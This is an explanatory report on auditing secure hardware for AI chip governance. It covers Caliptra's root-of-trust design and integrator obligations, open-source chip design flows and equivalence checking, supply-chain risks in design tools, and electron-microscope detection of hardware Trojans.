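Caliptra can run in two modes. In passive mode, the only one the 1.x versions offer, it keeps a record of what the host chip loads. When an AI accelerator containing Caliptra powers on, the accelerator's own boot ROM and Caliptra's ROM both start. The accelerator's ROM passes Caliptra's firmware through a shared 256 KiB buffer, and Caliptra's ROM checks the firmware's signatures and runs it. The accelerator's ROM then hashes the accelerator's first piece of firmware and stores the hash in Caliptra before running that firmware. Each later stage does the same for the next, and Caliptra can later sign the whole record for a remote verifier.

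Caliptra's ROM can hold only eight measurements before Caliptra's main firmware takes over. If the accelerator sends more, CHIPS Alliance requires attestation to stay off until the next full restart, since the record would be incomplete. In passive mode, Caliptra signs whatever hashes the accelerator supplies. It does not check the accelerator's firmware or prevent it from running.

Version 2.0 added subsystem mode, which gives Caliptra control over the boot. Caliptra first checks its own firmware, then a signed list of the firmware that belongs on the chip. It then checks the code for a second small processor, the manufacturer control unit, which runs the chip maker's own software. That processor fetches the rest of the chip's firmware and has Caliptra authorise each piece. Caliptra's output signals let the chip's other processors start only after their firmware has passed. A governance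 block that had to withhold permission to run large jobs would need a similar connection.

Caliptra's own firmware needs two signatures, one from the chip's vendor and one from its owner. This could give an operator or a government joint control, with the power to refuse an update that the vendor wanted to install, but only if the chip has a hash of the owner's key in its fuses. Caliptra then rejects firmware that this owner has not signed. Without the hash, Caliptra accepts the owner's key that arrives with the firmware and reports that key in its certificates. A remote verifier could then notice a change of owner, but Caliptra would not prevent it.

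### Versions 2.0 and 2.1

The wider subsystem in version 2.0 also includes a life-cycle controller and a fuse controller. Integrators, the companies that build Caliptra into their chips, previously had to design these parts themselves, so outsiders can now inspect more of the path between a chip's stored secrets and its keys. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a post on Microsoft's Azure blog, reports that the whole subsystem contains 1,640,145 logic gates. About 62% of them are in the cryptographic accelerators and the circuits that store and move keys. CHIPS Alliance puts Caliptra's area at about a quarter of a square millimetre in a modern process, a negligible part of an AI chip of several hundred square millimetres.

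Version 2.0 introduced ML-DSA, a signature scheme designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Caliptra's certificates now carry both an ML-DSA signature and a conventional one, so a forger would have to break both. CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced version 2.1 of the RTL on 15 October 2025. This version adds ML-KEM, which lets two devices agree on a secret key that a future quantum computer should not be able to recover from recorded traffic.

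Both schemes run on a separate circuit called Adams Bridge, which an update cannot add to chips made from the 1.x RTL. Those chips can still check their firmware using LMS, an older type of quantum-resistant signature. An auditor therefore needs to know which version of Caliptra a chip contains. CHIPS Alliance numbers the RTL, the boot ROM and the later firmware separately and lists which combinations work together.

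Version 2.1 also implements L.O.C.K., short for Layered Open-source Cryptographic Key-management, a scheme for drives that encrypt everything they store. Microsoft and Google developed it with the storage makers Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm. Such a drive can erase its contents almost instantly by destroying the encryption key, but its owner normally has to trust that the drive's firmware kept no copy of the key. L.O.C.K. isolates the keys in hardware and produces signed evidence of the erasure. This helps Microsoft and Google, which have to retire drives that once held customers' data.

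### What the integrator still supplies

The rule against changing the code has exceptions. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Integration Specification* lists RTL files that companies should adapt or replace, mostly for circuits that switch clocks on and off or pass signals between parts of a chip with different clocks. Companies must also replace seven generic building blocks with cells from their foundry's library. These changes are routine, but they mean that an auditor cannot expect a company's files to match the public release exactly.

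Most of the integrator's work lies outside the published block. Any of these parts could undo Caliptra's guarantees while the shared code stayed exactly as the founders wrote it:

| What the integrator must do | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Put a different secret seed in each chip's fuses and allow no debug path to substitute another | One chip could present another's identity |
| Build a secret key into the gates, which Caliptra uses to decrypt the seed | Someone who knew this key and read the fuses could copy the chip's identity |
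| Take Caliptra's clock from an oscillator on the chip | An attacker could disturb an external clock during a signature check |
| Tell Caliptra when the host chip enters debug mode | Caliptra would keep its keys and report a locked chip while someone probed it |
| Give each component on the internal bus its own number | One component could pose as another and deposit false measurements |
| Measure all code and settings that can change | Unmeasured code would never appear in an attestation |

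Caliptra's boot ROM and working memory deserve particular attention from an inspector. They are not part of the published RTL because every foundry has its own memory circuits. If the integrator filled the ROM with altered code, Caliptra would run that code before any check took place. Altered working memory could return the genuine firmware while Caliptra computed the hash, then return different instructions when Caliptra ran the firmware.

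An example in the specification shows that the necessary circuit would not look unusual. In CHIPS Alliance's example, a company might surround Caliptra's memories with its own error-correcting logic, which can also return wrong data on command for testing. A signal must disable this function in production chips, and an inspector who found such a circuit would have to confirm that the signal did so.

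The source of random numbers is just as sensitive. The integrator supplies a physical noise source, and Caliptra tests its output by counting the ones in each window of 2,048 bits. The upper limit depends on *H*, the integrator's estimate of how much randomness each bit contains, where 1 corresponds to a fair coin:

upper limit = 1 + critbinom(2048, 2^(−*H*), 1 − 2^(−40))

The critbinom function gives the number of ones that a working source with this bias would exceed with a probability of at most 2^(−40), or less than once in a trillion windows. If *H* is 0.5, a bit may be 1 about 71% of the time, and the upper limit is 1,591. The test also rejects windows with fewer than 457 ones. As with Earl Grey, a counterfeit source that replayed a well-balanced sequence would pass every time.

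This matters most at the factory, where Caliptra in subsystem mode can create a chip's secret seed from its own random number generator. A chip maker that knew both the generator's sequence and the key built into the gates could reconstruct every chip's seed and sign false attestations that appear to come from those chips. A company can also have another part of the host chip supply Caliptra's random numbers. CHIPS Alliance warns that Caliptra's hardware then cannot give the same guarantees, especially against voltage or clock glitches during boot.

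A company can remove one of Caliptra's protections by accident. Caliptra performs some computations redundantly to resist fault injection, but synthesis tools delete redundant logic to save space. The RTL therefore tags the important cells, and integrators must set their tools to leave tagged cells alone. They must also compare the finished netlist with the RTL to confirm that the protections survived. A chip that lost them would probably still pass its functional tests, because the missing logic matters only during an attack.

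The specification requires the clock to come from the chip itself, but only recommends protection against attackers who stop, glitch or overclock it. Attacks that open the chip's package are outside CHIPS Alliance's threat model, though an owner who objects to a rule imposed on their AI chip might well be willing to open the package.

### Claiming conformity and publishing reviews

A chip maker can use the code without anyone's approval, but according to Keysight's *Caliptra Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness*, it must complete a trademark audit before it can claim that a product uses Caliptra. Many manufacturers combine this audit with an assessment under S.A.F.E., the Open Compute Project's scheme for independent security reviews. Thales' *Strengthening the Fundamental Security Pillars for Caliptra* cites two requirements from the project's checklist. The secret seed must come from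 a generator with a standards-compliant source of randomness, and the identity certificates must use set formats and key sizes.

For most items in the integration requirements, CHIPS Alliance asks the company integrating Caliptra for a "statement of conformance", a written assurance that it has done the work. These statements cover the clock, the debug signals and the absence of any path for injecting a false seed. A few items require more, such as tests on finished chips to show that nobody can read the fuses through a debug path in normal use. The requirements do not oblige companies to publish the statements or the test results.

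Outsiders can see much more of the evidence about Caliptra, the shared block. Bryankel writes that each release comes with its test programs, validation results and coverage reports, and CHIPS Alliance shows current test status on public dashboards. OpenTitan, by contrast, reserves its full coverage reports for paying members. Specialist firms have tried to prove properties of Caliptra's design mathematically, in addition to the founders' own checks.

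The main public security review dates from August and September 2023, when NCC Group, a security company hired by Microsoft, assessed version 0.9. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) covers the boot ROM, the first firmware stage and the main firmware. According to NCC Group's full report, the assessment followed the requirements of S.A.F.E. The assessment took place before the first full release, when the developers could still correct the ROM.

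The 2023 report does not cover the circuit design (RTL), and it predates Adams Bridge, L.O.C.K. and the subsystem. CHIPS Alliance's slides describe the RTL as also audited under S.A.F.E., but no report of that audit appears to be public. In July 2026 Thales was still referring readers to the 2023 report as the project's security assessment. A government considering version 2.1 would have the source and the test results, but would have to commission its own review of most of the new parts.

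### Which chips contain it

Companies have announced plans for Caliptra more readily than they have identified finished products. The public evidence varies from firm commitments to little more than membership:

- **Microsoft and Google.** The 2.0 specification calls Caliptra a "committed intercept" for both companies' own cloud chips, meaning that they have committed to include it in a planned generation. It names no chip.
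- **AMD.** The same commitment covers AMD's server products. ITdaily's *AMD Epyc Venice* reports that AMD's Venice server processor has post-quantum cryptography in its root of trust. That would fit Caliptra 2.x, but another design could have the same feature.
- **Nvidia.** It helped to found Caliptra and also has its own proprietary root of trust for each family of GPUs, as Menting (2025), in *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks*, points out.
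- **Axiado.** This maker of server security chips has announced a named product. Axiado says that its TCU, a security processor, includes Caliptra 1.0. The announcement does not show how many chips the company has sold.
- **Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm.** They helped to design L.O.C.K., which suggests that they intend to use it, but Microsoft's account of the work names no drive.
- **Marvell, Nuvoton, ASPEED and ScaleFlux.** CHIPS Alliance counts them as members of the Caliptra community, which is not evidence of a product.

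Menting, an analyst at ABI Research, wrote in December 2025 that the vendors she discussed had not yet announced individual product lines, and that she expected adoption to accelerate in 2026. None of these sources identifies a processor, GPU or drive on sale with Caliptra inside. Large cloud companies often say little about the chips they make for their own use, so the block may be running in data centres unannounced.

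A buyer with access to a chip could check its certificates for evidence of Caliptra. The specification prescribes the wording of Caliptra's certificates, including the name "Caliptra 1.0 IDevID" for a device's hardware identity. A certificate with that name would amount to a claim that the chip contains Caliptra, but it would not prove that the published circuit was there, because any manufacturer could copy the wording.

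### Commercial rivals and rival states

Caliptra shows that competitors can agree on a small security block, publish it and accept being outvoted on its design. They could do this partly because the block doesn't help any of them win customers, as AMD would not gain sales from Nvidia by keeping its method of hashing firmware more secret. The founders also kept the scope narrow, which left less to disagree about. A governance block that only counted operations and signed the total would be easier to agree on than one that also enforced licences and checked locations.

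The large buyers gave suppliers a strong reason to take part. Menting writes that cloud companies "dictate the direction" and that suppliers of security designs will have to follow. Microsoft and Google wanted Caliptra because it protects them from tampered firmware in chips they buy. But the biggest buyers of AI chips would have little reason to demand a governance block from Nvidia or AMD, because it would limit their own computing. Governments would have to create the demand through purchasing rules, export licences or a treaty.

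The founders are also all American companies, subject to the same courts. The storage makers that joined them for L.O.C.K. include companies from South Korea and Japan, both allies of the United States. Losing a committee vote may force a company to redo some engineering. The risk would be greater for a government, which might have to accept a change it believed would help an adversary disable its computers.

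Some companies with Chinese ties belong to CHIPS Alliance, which hosts Caliptra. Menting lists Futurewei, Huawei's American research arm, among its core members, and CHIPS Alliance lists Wayne Dai of VeriSilicon, a chip-design company based in Shanghai, on its governing board. This shows that the host organisation is open to such companies, but it is weak evidence about trust between states, because neither company is among the founders that control Caliptra and neither speaks for the Chinese government.

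A Chinese chip maker could nevertheless take the published code, have its own engineers review it and build it into an accelerator without asking the founders. An agreement between rival states could name one release as the reference for both sides, although the same RTL would become a different layout at each factory. Later changes would be harder to agree on. Under Caliptra's three-quarters rule, one state could be outvoted on a change to its own chips. If every change needed unanimous consent, one state could hold up the repair of a flaw it was exploiting.

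Adding even a simple governance function would involve the committee. Caliptra has 64 general-purpose input wires, and a host chip could in principle use one to signal that a counter had passed an agreed limit. So far the committee has assigned only one wire, which indicates whether the chip's fuses have been wiped. CHIPS Alliance forbids integrators from inventing their own uses for the others because those uses could weaken the design's security. A chip maker could instead put the function in the manufacturer control unit, but that unit runs the chip maker's own firmware, which the company doesn't have to publish.

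The parts of the chip that the integrator supplies would probably cause more trouble between states than the shared block. Microsoft can accept a supplier's written assurance about fuses and debug wires because it has a contract and can stop buying from a supplier that lied. A government inspecting a rival's accelerators has no comparable leverage over the company that made them. It would want to inspect for itself the memories, the noise source and the wiring around Caliptra, but the manufacturer has not agreed to publish those parts.

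## Making the same design at several foundries with open tools

If two rival states adopted the same release of Caliptra as a reference, each would probably want its chips made at a foundry it trusted. The two layouts would differ, so the states would have to agree in advance on which layers of the design must match and how to check that they do.

### What "identical" can mean

Consider a small part of a secure boot circuit that allows the boot only if the firmware's signature is valid and the debug port is closed. Its RTL could be a single line:

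allowed = valid AND closed

Two foundries can use the same line of RTL, because RTL does not depend on the manufacturing process, but their netlists may differ. The synthesis program might choose a single AND gate from one foundry's library, and a NAND gate followed by an inverter from the other's because that combination is smaller or faster there. Both netlists would still set "allowed" to 1 only when both inputs are 1. Designers could make the netlists match by limiting the program to gates that both libraries contain, but the resulting circuit would probably be somewhat larger or slower.

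The layouts cannot match, because a layout is a drawing for one particular process. The American foundry SkyWater and IHP, a German research institute with its own production line, both offer processes known as 130-nanometre. But *Integrated Circuits design using open-source EDA tools and open-source PDK's* (Herman, 2025) lists five layers of metal wiring and 1.8-volt logic for SkyWater, against seven layers and 1.2 volts for IHP. A wire on IHP's sixth layer has no corresponding layer in SkyWater's process. Rescaling the whole drawing would not help, since each foundry sets its own minimum width and spacing for every layer. Foundries enforce these limits with a design rule check, a program that rejects any layout with a shape too narrow or too close to its neighbour.

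Zero ASIC's *Silicon Compiler Dashboard* shows how much the results vary when the company's software compiles a tiny demonstration circuit, "heartbeat", for several processes. The circuit takes up 776 square micrometres in SkyWater's process, 1,306 in IHP's and 3,353 in a 180-nanometre process from GlobalFoundries, another American foundry. Its top clock speeds are 207, 553 and 220 MHz, respectively.

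Designers who want a circuit at a second foundry therefore generate a new layout. For analogue circuits, which people usually draw by hand, *ReLay* (2026) describes turning a layout into a program that can redraw it under another process's rules. Digital designs need new memory blocks and a new clock speed. AI agents now do some of this work. *HighTide* (2026) reports that agents adapted several designs to SkyWater's process, including NVDLA, an AI accelerator that Nvidia published. Such automation makes a second layout easier to produce, but an inspector still has to check it separately.

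### Equivalence checking

The RTL is the only layer that two foundries can share completely, so each side needs evidence that its own netlist follows from it. Equivalence checking provides this as a mathematical proof. For a circuit with *n* input bits and no storage, *RTLREX* (2026) gives a condition that amounts to:

f_RTL(x) = f_netlist(x) for every x in {0,1}^n

Here *x* is one combination of input bits, and the two functions give the outputs of the RTL and the netlist. The boot circuit above has two inputs, so a person could check all four combinations. A circuit that compares two 256-bit hashes has 512 inputs, and no computer could try 2^512 combinations.

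A checker can instead feed the same inputs to both versions and add a gate that outputs 1 whenever their results differ. A solver then searches for an input that makes this gate output 1. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the versions are equivalent. If it finds one, engineers have an exact example of the error. The solver may also run out of time before it does either.

Real chips contain storage, so checkers usually pair each storage element in the RTL with its counterpart in the netlist, then compare the logic between storage elements in the two versions. Pairing is harder when a synthesis program has moved or merged storage elements. Checkers can then raise false alarms or fail to finish on large designs, according to *A Novel Mutation Based Method for Detecting FPGA Logic Synthesis Tool Bugs* (2025).

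The proof covers only the circuit's logic, not how much information the circuit leaks through its power use. It can also miss the deletion of redundant logic, such as Caliptra's protections against fault injection, because the netlist still gives the right output for every input without that logic.

Another program extracts the gates and wires from the finished layout and compares them with the netlist. Together, the two checks test whether the file sent to the foundry matches the RTL. An outsider needs the netlist, the layout and the foundry's description of its cells to repeat these checks. All three are confidential for Nuvoton's OpenTitan chip.

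### Two chips from IHP

In 2020, Google and SkyWater published the process design kit for one SkyWater process, which removed the confidentiality problem for that process. Designers can download the kit without a non-disclosure agreement or export-control restrictions and may share their final layouts, according to SkyWater's *SKY's the Limit with the SKY130 Open-Source PDK*. GlobalFoundries and IHP later published kits too. Google also paid for shared production runs, which spread the cost of one set of masks across many designs. Google's *Open source PDKs joining the Linux Foundation's CHIPS Alliance* (2023) reports eight runs at SkyWater and a test run at GlobalFoundries, with 360 designs in total.

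Free design programs can use these kits. Yosys turns RTL into a netlist, and OpenROAD places the gates and routes the wires. A German project called HEP used both to make a security chip with functions similar to those of a root of trust. In *Evaluating an open-source hardware approach from HDL to GDS*, Henkes, Reith and colleagues describe the chip, which has a small RISC-V processor and a circuit for AES encryption. The second version also splits secret data into random shares, so that the chip's power use reveals less about the key.

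HEP used open design programs for its first chips, but other parts of the process were closed. IHP's published kit did not exist when the project began, so the team used the institute's confidential one. The team also needed commercial software to insert test circuits and to run the final layout checks, which found no errors. Before production, IHP used its own software to fill empty areas with metal, which keeps the layers even. Anyone comparing images of a finished chip with the team's layout would therefore see extra shapes.

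The chip also lacked two parts that a root of trust needs. The team found no suitable open design for memory that keeps its contents without power, or for a trustworthy random number generator. Without them, a chip cannot store a permanent identity or generate its own keys.

ETH Zurich and the University of Bologna went further with Basilisk, a processor that can run Linux. Scheffler, Sauter and colleagues presented the design in *Basilisk* (2024), and Sauter, Benz and colleagues measured the finished chips in *Basilisk* (2025). Basilisk's RTL, process kit, standard cells and design programs are all public. The thesis *Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions* (2026) still describes it as the largest chip made this way.

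| | HEP, first two chips | Basilisk |
|---|---|---|
| Process | IHP, 130 nm | IHP, 130 nm |
| Area | 11.5 and 13.7 mm² | 34 mm² |
| Clock speed | 25 MHz (target) | 62 MHz at normal voltage, up to 102 MHz |
| RTL | Published | Published |
| Process kit and cells | Confidential | Published |
| Synthesis and layout programs | Open, except for inserting test circuits | Open |

With an open flow, an outsider can regenerate a chip's netlist and layout and look for differences, but cannot watch IHP make the masks or process the silicon. Sauter and colleagues argue that such a flow lets anyone verify an entire chip step by step, without "blind trust" in its suppliers, but this is true only as far as the layout. Even the layout checks were incomplete. Yazici (2025), in *IHP OpenPDK Roadmap*, reported that IHP's public version of them covered 85% of the design rules.

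### The cost in size and speed

Open programs produce larger circuits than commercial ones. In *Using Open Source EDA Tools in ASICs for HEP* (here HEP means high-energy physics, not the German project), Freitas, Guimarães and colleagues (2025) ran the same RTL through both kinds of program, using IHP's published kit and a 50 MHz clock. The open programs' version of a small control circuit took up 53% more area and used an estimated 118% more power. Their version of a noise filter took up about twice the area and used more than three times the power.

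Much of the gap may come from synthesis. *Toward Sustainable and Transparent Benchmarking for Academic Physical Design Research* (2026) tested combinations of open and commercial programs on an encryption circuit and found that replacing commercial synthesis with Yosys noticeably increased power consumption. The Basilisk team's improvements to Yosys reduced the area of the processor's standard cells by more than a third and raised its estimated clock speed from 33 to 77 MHz.

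The age of the published processes matters more than the quality of the programs. Zero ASIC's dashboard includes Caliptra's circuit for computing SHA-512 hashes:

| Process | Area | Top clock speed |
|---|---|---|
| SkyWater, 130 nm | 0.98 mm² | 15.7 MHz |
| IHP, 130 nm | 1.83 mm² | 37.5 MHz |
| GlobalFoundries, 180 nm | 4.80 mm² | 17.9 MHz |

In each of these processes, that one circuit is several times larger than all of Caliptra in a modern process, which CHIPS Alliance puts at a quarter of a square millimetre.

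These speeds are adequate for checking firmware when a server starts, because the delay would be too short to notice. SHA-512 processes data in 128-byte blocks and mixes each block in 80 rounds. If the circuit completes one round per clock tick, IHP's version can hash a megabyte in about 17 milliseconds and SkyWater's in about 40.

Size is a tighter limit. HEP's 256 kilobytes of working memory took up 10.2 mm², most of its first chip. Caliptra's shared buffer alone needs as much memory, and the full 2.1 subsystem has about 1.6 million gates, compared with Basilisk's 1.1 million in standard cells. A complete Caliptra in IHP's process would probably be larger than Basilisk. A simpler root of trust, with a small processor and a few cryptographic circuits, would fit comfortably.

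The missing parts are becoming available, at least for research. According to idw, a German science news service, academic designers can now get access to one-time-programmable memory and to circuits that derive an identity from tiny variations between chips. The supplier of a memory block may not have published its layout, however, so an auditor would have to ask. HEP's successor, DI-SIGN-HEP, is also working on permanent memory.

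The same project aims to make Caliptra easier to build with open tools. Caliptra's RTL is in SystemVerilog, which Yosys long handled poorly, and DFKI, a German AI research centre in the project, describes Caliptra as almost exclusively usable with proprietary tools. That now looks too pessimistic for individual blocks, since Zero ASIC has compiled Caliptra's hash circuit for all three published processes. Basilisk's developers have also written an extension that lets Yosys read SystemVerilog directly.

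A governance block that monitors an AI accelerator is a harder case. At 37.5 MHz, IHP's version of the hash circuit would process about 60 megabytes per second, far too slow for the accelerator's memory. More importantly, a block on the same piece of silicon as the accelerator has to use the accelerator's process, whose design kit is confidential. *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (2025) lists the lack of advanced open kits among the main obstacles to more open AI chips. The paper describes ongoing work with open programs on a 22-nanometre design, but that process is still far from those used for leading accelerators.

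One compromise is to make a separate governance chip in a published process and put it in the same package as the accelerator. The owner would find it harder to reach the wires between the two chips than if they were on a circuit board. IHP is developing an open kit for interposers, the silicon bases that connect several chips in a package, but *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* warns that fast connections between chips may be the hardest part to make open.

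Making a root of trust easier to audit seems worth a few extra square millimetres of chip area. But builders of the circuits that watch the computation itself currently have to choose between a published manufacturing process and one that is fast enough.

### Where designers can have chips made

Access to the published processes has depended on a few small companies. Efabless, which ran most of the shared production at SkyWater, closed abruptly in early 2025, citing "funding challenges", according to Tom's Hardware's *Efabless shuts down, fate of Tiny Tapeout chip production projects unclear*. At the time, Tiny Tapeout, which combines many small designs on one chip, had one batch awaiting packaging and another still at the foundry, according to its *Efabless shuts down*.

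Other companies have since restored access. Jeff DiCorpo and Mohamed Kassem, both from Efabless, founded ChipFoundry to offer runs at SkyWater. Tim Ansell, who started Google's free runs, founded wafer.space to do the same at GlobalFoundries. In May, Ansell (2026) announced in *Run 1 Wafers Have arrived* that his first wafers had come back after 12 weeks at the foundry. Tiny Tapeout confirmed in *wafer.space GF180* that one of its own chips worked.

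| Service | Process | Price | What the customer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChipFoundry | SkyWater, 130 nm | $996 per mm² | 100 packaged chips |
| IHP | IHP, 130 nm | €1,500 per mm² | 20 unpackaged chips |
| wafer.space | GlobalFoundries, 180 nm | $8,000 for 20 mm² | 1,000 unpackaged chips |

The first two prices come from Herman's December 2025 comparison, and the third from wafer.space's *Budget silicon manufacturing*. As of early December 2026, wafer.space was about to close orders for its third run, with delivery due in the second quarter of 2027. Tiny Tapeout (2026) lists batches for all three processes that year.

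A laboratory could therefore have the same small RTL design made at three foundries for tens of thousands of dollars. Regular supply is less certain, because ChipFoundry goes ahead with a run only if customers fill at least half the places, and IHP plans two open runs a year if it receives enough orders. IHP also keeps ownership of chips from its free runs and lends them to users, and export rules may apply outside the European Union.

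SkyWater and GlobalFoundries are American and IHP is German, so these foundries alone would not satisfy two rival blocs. Herman also lists a 55-nanometre kit for use with iEDA, a Chinese set of open layout programs, but describes it as work in progress with only "abstracted views", which suggests that the full drawings of the cells are missing. If China had a complete published kit, each bloc could make its own version of a governance chip, and the versions could check each other's results, as Petrie and Aarne suggest for processors from different manufacturers. Chips with the same RTL should agree at every clock tick when they receive the same inputs, even if one runs more slowly, but they would also share any flaw in that RTL.

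### Attacks through the design software

Publishing the RTL and the process kit doesn't help much if someone has tampered with the design tools that connect them. OpenROAD's *Driving an open-source based vision for a resilient supply chain* argues that people can inspect open design tools to make sure they add no Trojan. This is difficult because the tools depend on a lot of outside code. Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias (2026), in *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?*, found that third-party libraries account for about 90% of the functions built into Yosys. Some of the libraries that the design tools use had not changed for more than a decade.

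Hashmat and colleagues listed ways an attacker could exploit this. Each path in their model starts with a type of software attack, such as a compromised build system, then lists the control the attacker gains, the resulting attack on the chip design and the stage at which it occurs. The path ends in a leaked design, an altered design or a disrupted project. A program combined the steps that could follow one another and produced 717 paths.

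The team then rated each path by how much evidence from real design programs supported it. It rated 60 paths as highly feasible, 346 as medium and 311 as low. A low rating means there was little evidence, not that the attack is impossible. Hardware Trojans and backdoors were the largest group, with 216 paths, but none was rated highly feasible. The 60 highly feasible paths involve either disrupting the design work or tampering with the design in other ways.

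The researchers carried out three laboratory attacks by interfering with library code that Yosys relies on. One copied the secret design, one kept Yosys from reading its input, and one altered the design as Yosys read it. The third attack is the most relevant to a governance block, but it produced an invalid netlist that made later stages fail, so engineers would have noticed. The experiments show that an attacker can change a design without touching Yosys's source code, but not that anyone has inserted a working backdoor this way.

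Commercial design software is not clearly safer. Hashmat and colleagues point out that Cadence, a leading supplier, also uses open-source components and has acknowledged that these may introduce vulnerabilities. Yosys is open source, so outsiders can at least count the libraries it uses.

One defence is the reproducible build, in which people using the same source and program versions on different computers should get identical files. If one computer has a corrupted library, its file will have a different hash. Kourzanov and Anmol (2026), in *Reproducibility in open-source RISC-V HW flows*, applied this to CVA6, the processor core in Basilisk. They packaged the simulators, the tests and everything these depend on so that other engineers can repeat the process. They have not yet extended this to the chip layout, where matching files would matter most to an inspector.

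Reproducible builds can't reveal a corrupted library that everyone uses, because every computer will produce the same wrong file. Detecting the corruption requires independent programs. *iEDA* (2023) reports that its developers used their own layout software to make three chips, with up to 1.5 million gates and in processes as fine as 28 nanometres. A Chinese laboratory could therefore do its layout with iEDA and an American one with OpenROAD, so neither would have to rely on the other's software.

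Independent programs produce different netlists and layouts from the same RTL, so inspectors cannot check them by comparing hashes. *Structural Mutation Based Differential Testing for FPGA Logic Synthesis Compilers* (2025) describes a method that feeds the same inputs to netlists from several synthesis programs and compares the outputs bit by bit. This method finds ordinary errors well, but it would almost certainly miss a Trojan triggered by one particular 128-bit value. An equivalence check would catch that Trojan if the Trojan changed any output or stored value that the checker compares.

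The checker also has to be independent. Yosys commonly uses a component called ABC to optimise a netlist and can also use it to check equivalence, so a corrupted copy of ABC could alter a design and then report the altered version as equivalent to the original. Two states that distrusted each other could each write or choose a checker and run it on both netlists. The published kits make this possible because they give the function of every cell.

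## Checking finished chips against the published layout

Equivalence checking covers the design only up to the file sent to the foundry. To learn whether the foundry made what the file describes, an inspector has to look at the chip itself. An electron microscope can show every logic gate but destroys the chip, while an infrared camera leaves it working but shows much less.

### Photographing a chip from the back

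A chip's transistors lie in the surface of the silicon, beneath several layers of metal wiring. An inspector starting from the top would have to strip off all the wiring to reach the gates, but from the back only bare silicon is in the way. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, presented at a security conference in 2023, Puschner, Moos and colleagues milled silicon from the back of each chip they tested, etched away more with choline hydroxide and photographed the exposed gates with a scanning electron microscope.

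The microscope covers only a tiny area at a time, so the picture of one chip consists of 4,225 separate images, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*. Software joins the images and overlays the layout on the result. The picture shows the chip from behind, so it is a mirror image of the layout. Small errors in joining had also stretched it into a slight trapezoid, so the team had to correct the perspective. The program then cuts out the picture of each standard cell and looks up the cell type the layout shows at that position.

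In these pictures, each type of cell has its own pattern of bright dots. The dots are vias, small metal plugs that connect the transistors to the wiring above. Where the layout has a filler cell, which contains no logic, the program checks for vias, because vias there would mean that someone had added a gate. Where the layout has a NAND gate, the program compares the picture with one of another NAND gate on the same chip. If the two differ too much, it marks the cell for a person to examine.

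The reference pictures come from the chip itself, so the program needs only each cell's type, position and outline, not the foundry's confidential drawing of it. But if someone had altered every NAND gate on the chip in the same way, the pictures would all match and the program would not detect the change.

### Forty planted changes

To measure how well this works, the researchers needed chips that differed from their layouts in known ways. Thorben Moos had designed four suitable chips during his doctorate and still had the layout files, so he altered the files instead of paying for altered chips. If a file shows a filler cell where the chip has a gate, the comparison looks the same as if an attacker had added the gate.

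Moos made ten such changes to each file at random positions. Four imitated an added gate, and six imitated a gate swapped for another. His colleagues then searched for them without knowing where they were.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells examined | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
| Added gates found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
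| Replaced gates found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Hours of imaging | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Hours of computing | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The searchers found 37 of the 40 changes, and the three they missed were all replaced gates on the 28-nanometre chip. They raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. Dust or debris on the chips caused 161 of them, and on the 28-nanometre chip a single speck could hide a whole row of cells. Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, told COMPAMED, a medical technology trade fair, that people could quickly sort out the false alarms by hand.

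Imaging and computing took 1 to 2.5 days per chip, not counting preparation. The team did not publish a price per chip. Becker called the procedure "relatively complex and expensive" and thought it worthwhile only when a company already had a concrete suspicion. He estimated that a better microscope would cost several million dollars. A government checking a treaty would probably accept costs that a chip company would not, since a few microscopes cost much less than the data centres it would be checking.

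Imaging time is a harder limit for AI chips. At the rate for the 28-nanometre chip, imaging a 500-square-millimetre accelerator would take one microscope about two years. A block the size of Caliptra, about a quarter of a square millimetre, would take about nine hours. However, leading accelerators have smaller gates and would need sharper images. Methods for preparing chips have advanced beyond 28 nanometres. *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits* (DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues, 2025) describes using an ion beam to remove the layers of entire 10-nanometre chips from the back.

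The comparison also checks only which standard cells are present, not how the upper layers of wiring connect them, and it leaves out memory blocks and analogue circuits. An inspector could confirm every gate in a root of trust this way and still miss a random number generator that someone had made predictable.

### Different logic, same appearance

The three misses might have been due to image quality, or to cells in the library that look alike however good the images are. Puschner and colleagues had released their images and altered layouts, so another team that included Moos could investigate without preparing new chips. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) found that both explanations were correct, but that better images alone would not solve the problem.

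They reduced each cell to the positions of its vias. A single picture can contain dust or miss a via, so they took 50 examples of each type of cell, lined them up and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them. This gave a clean reference pattern for each type. They then scored how similar two patterns are:

similarity = matching vias / (matching vias + unmatched vias)

Two vias match if they lie within half the process's minimum feature spacing of each other. The similarity of two patterns is the number of matching vias divided by the total of matching and unmatched vias, so identical patterns score 1. Two OR gates of different strengths had 12 matching vias and 4 unmatched ones, for a similarity of 12/16, or 0.75.

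The program searches for altered gates by comparing each cell on the chip with the reference patterns. It raises an alarm if another type fits the picture clearly better than the type named in the layout. The earlier program checked only whether a cell fitted its named type badly, so noise in the picture could easily cause a false alarm. Noise should make a cell fit every type worse, so much of it doesn't affect the new program's comparison.

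When Dorschel and colleagues applied this method to the 24 replaced gates from the earlier test, they found all of them:

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced gates missed, 2023 method | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Replaced gates missed, 2026 method | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False alarms, 2023 method | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| False alarms, 2026 method | 30 | over 5,000 | 16 | 91 |

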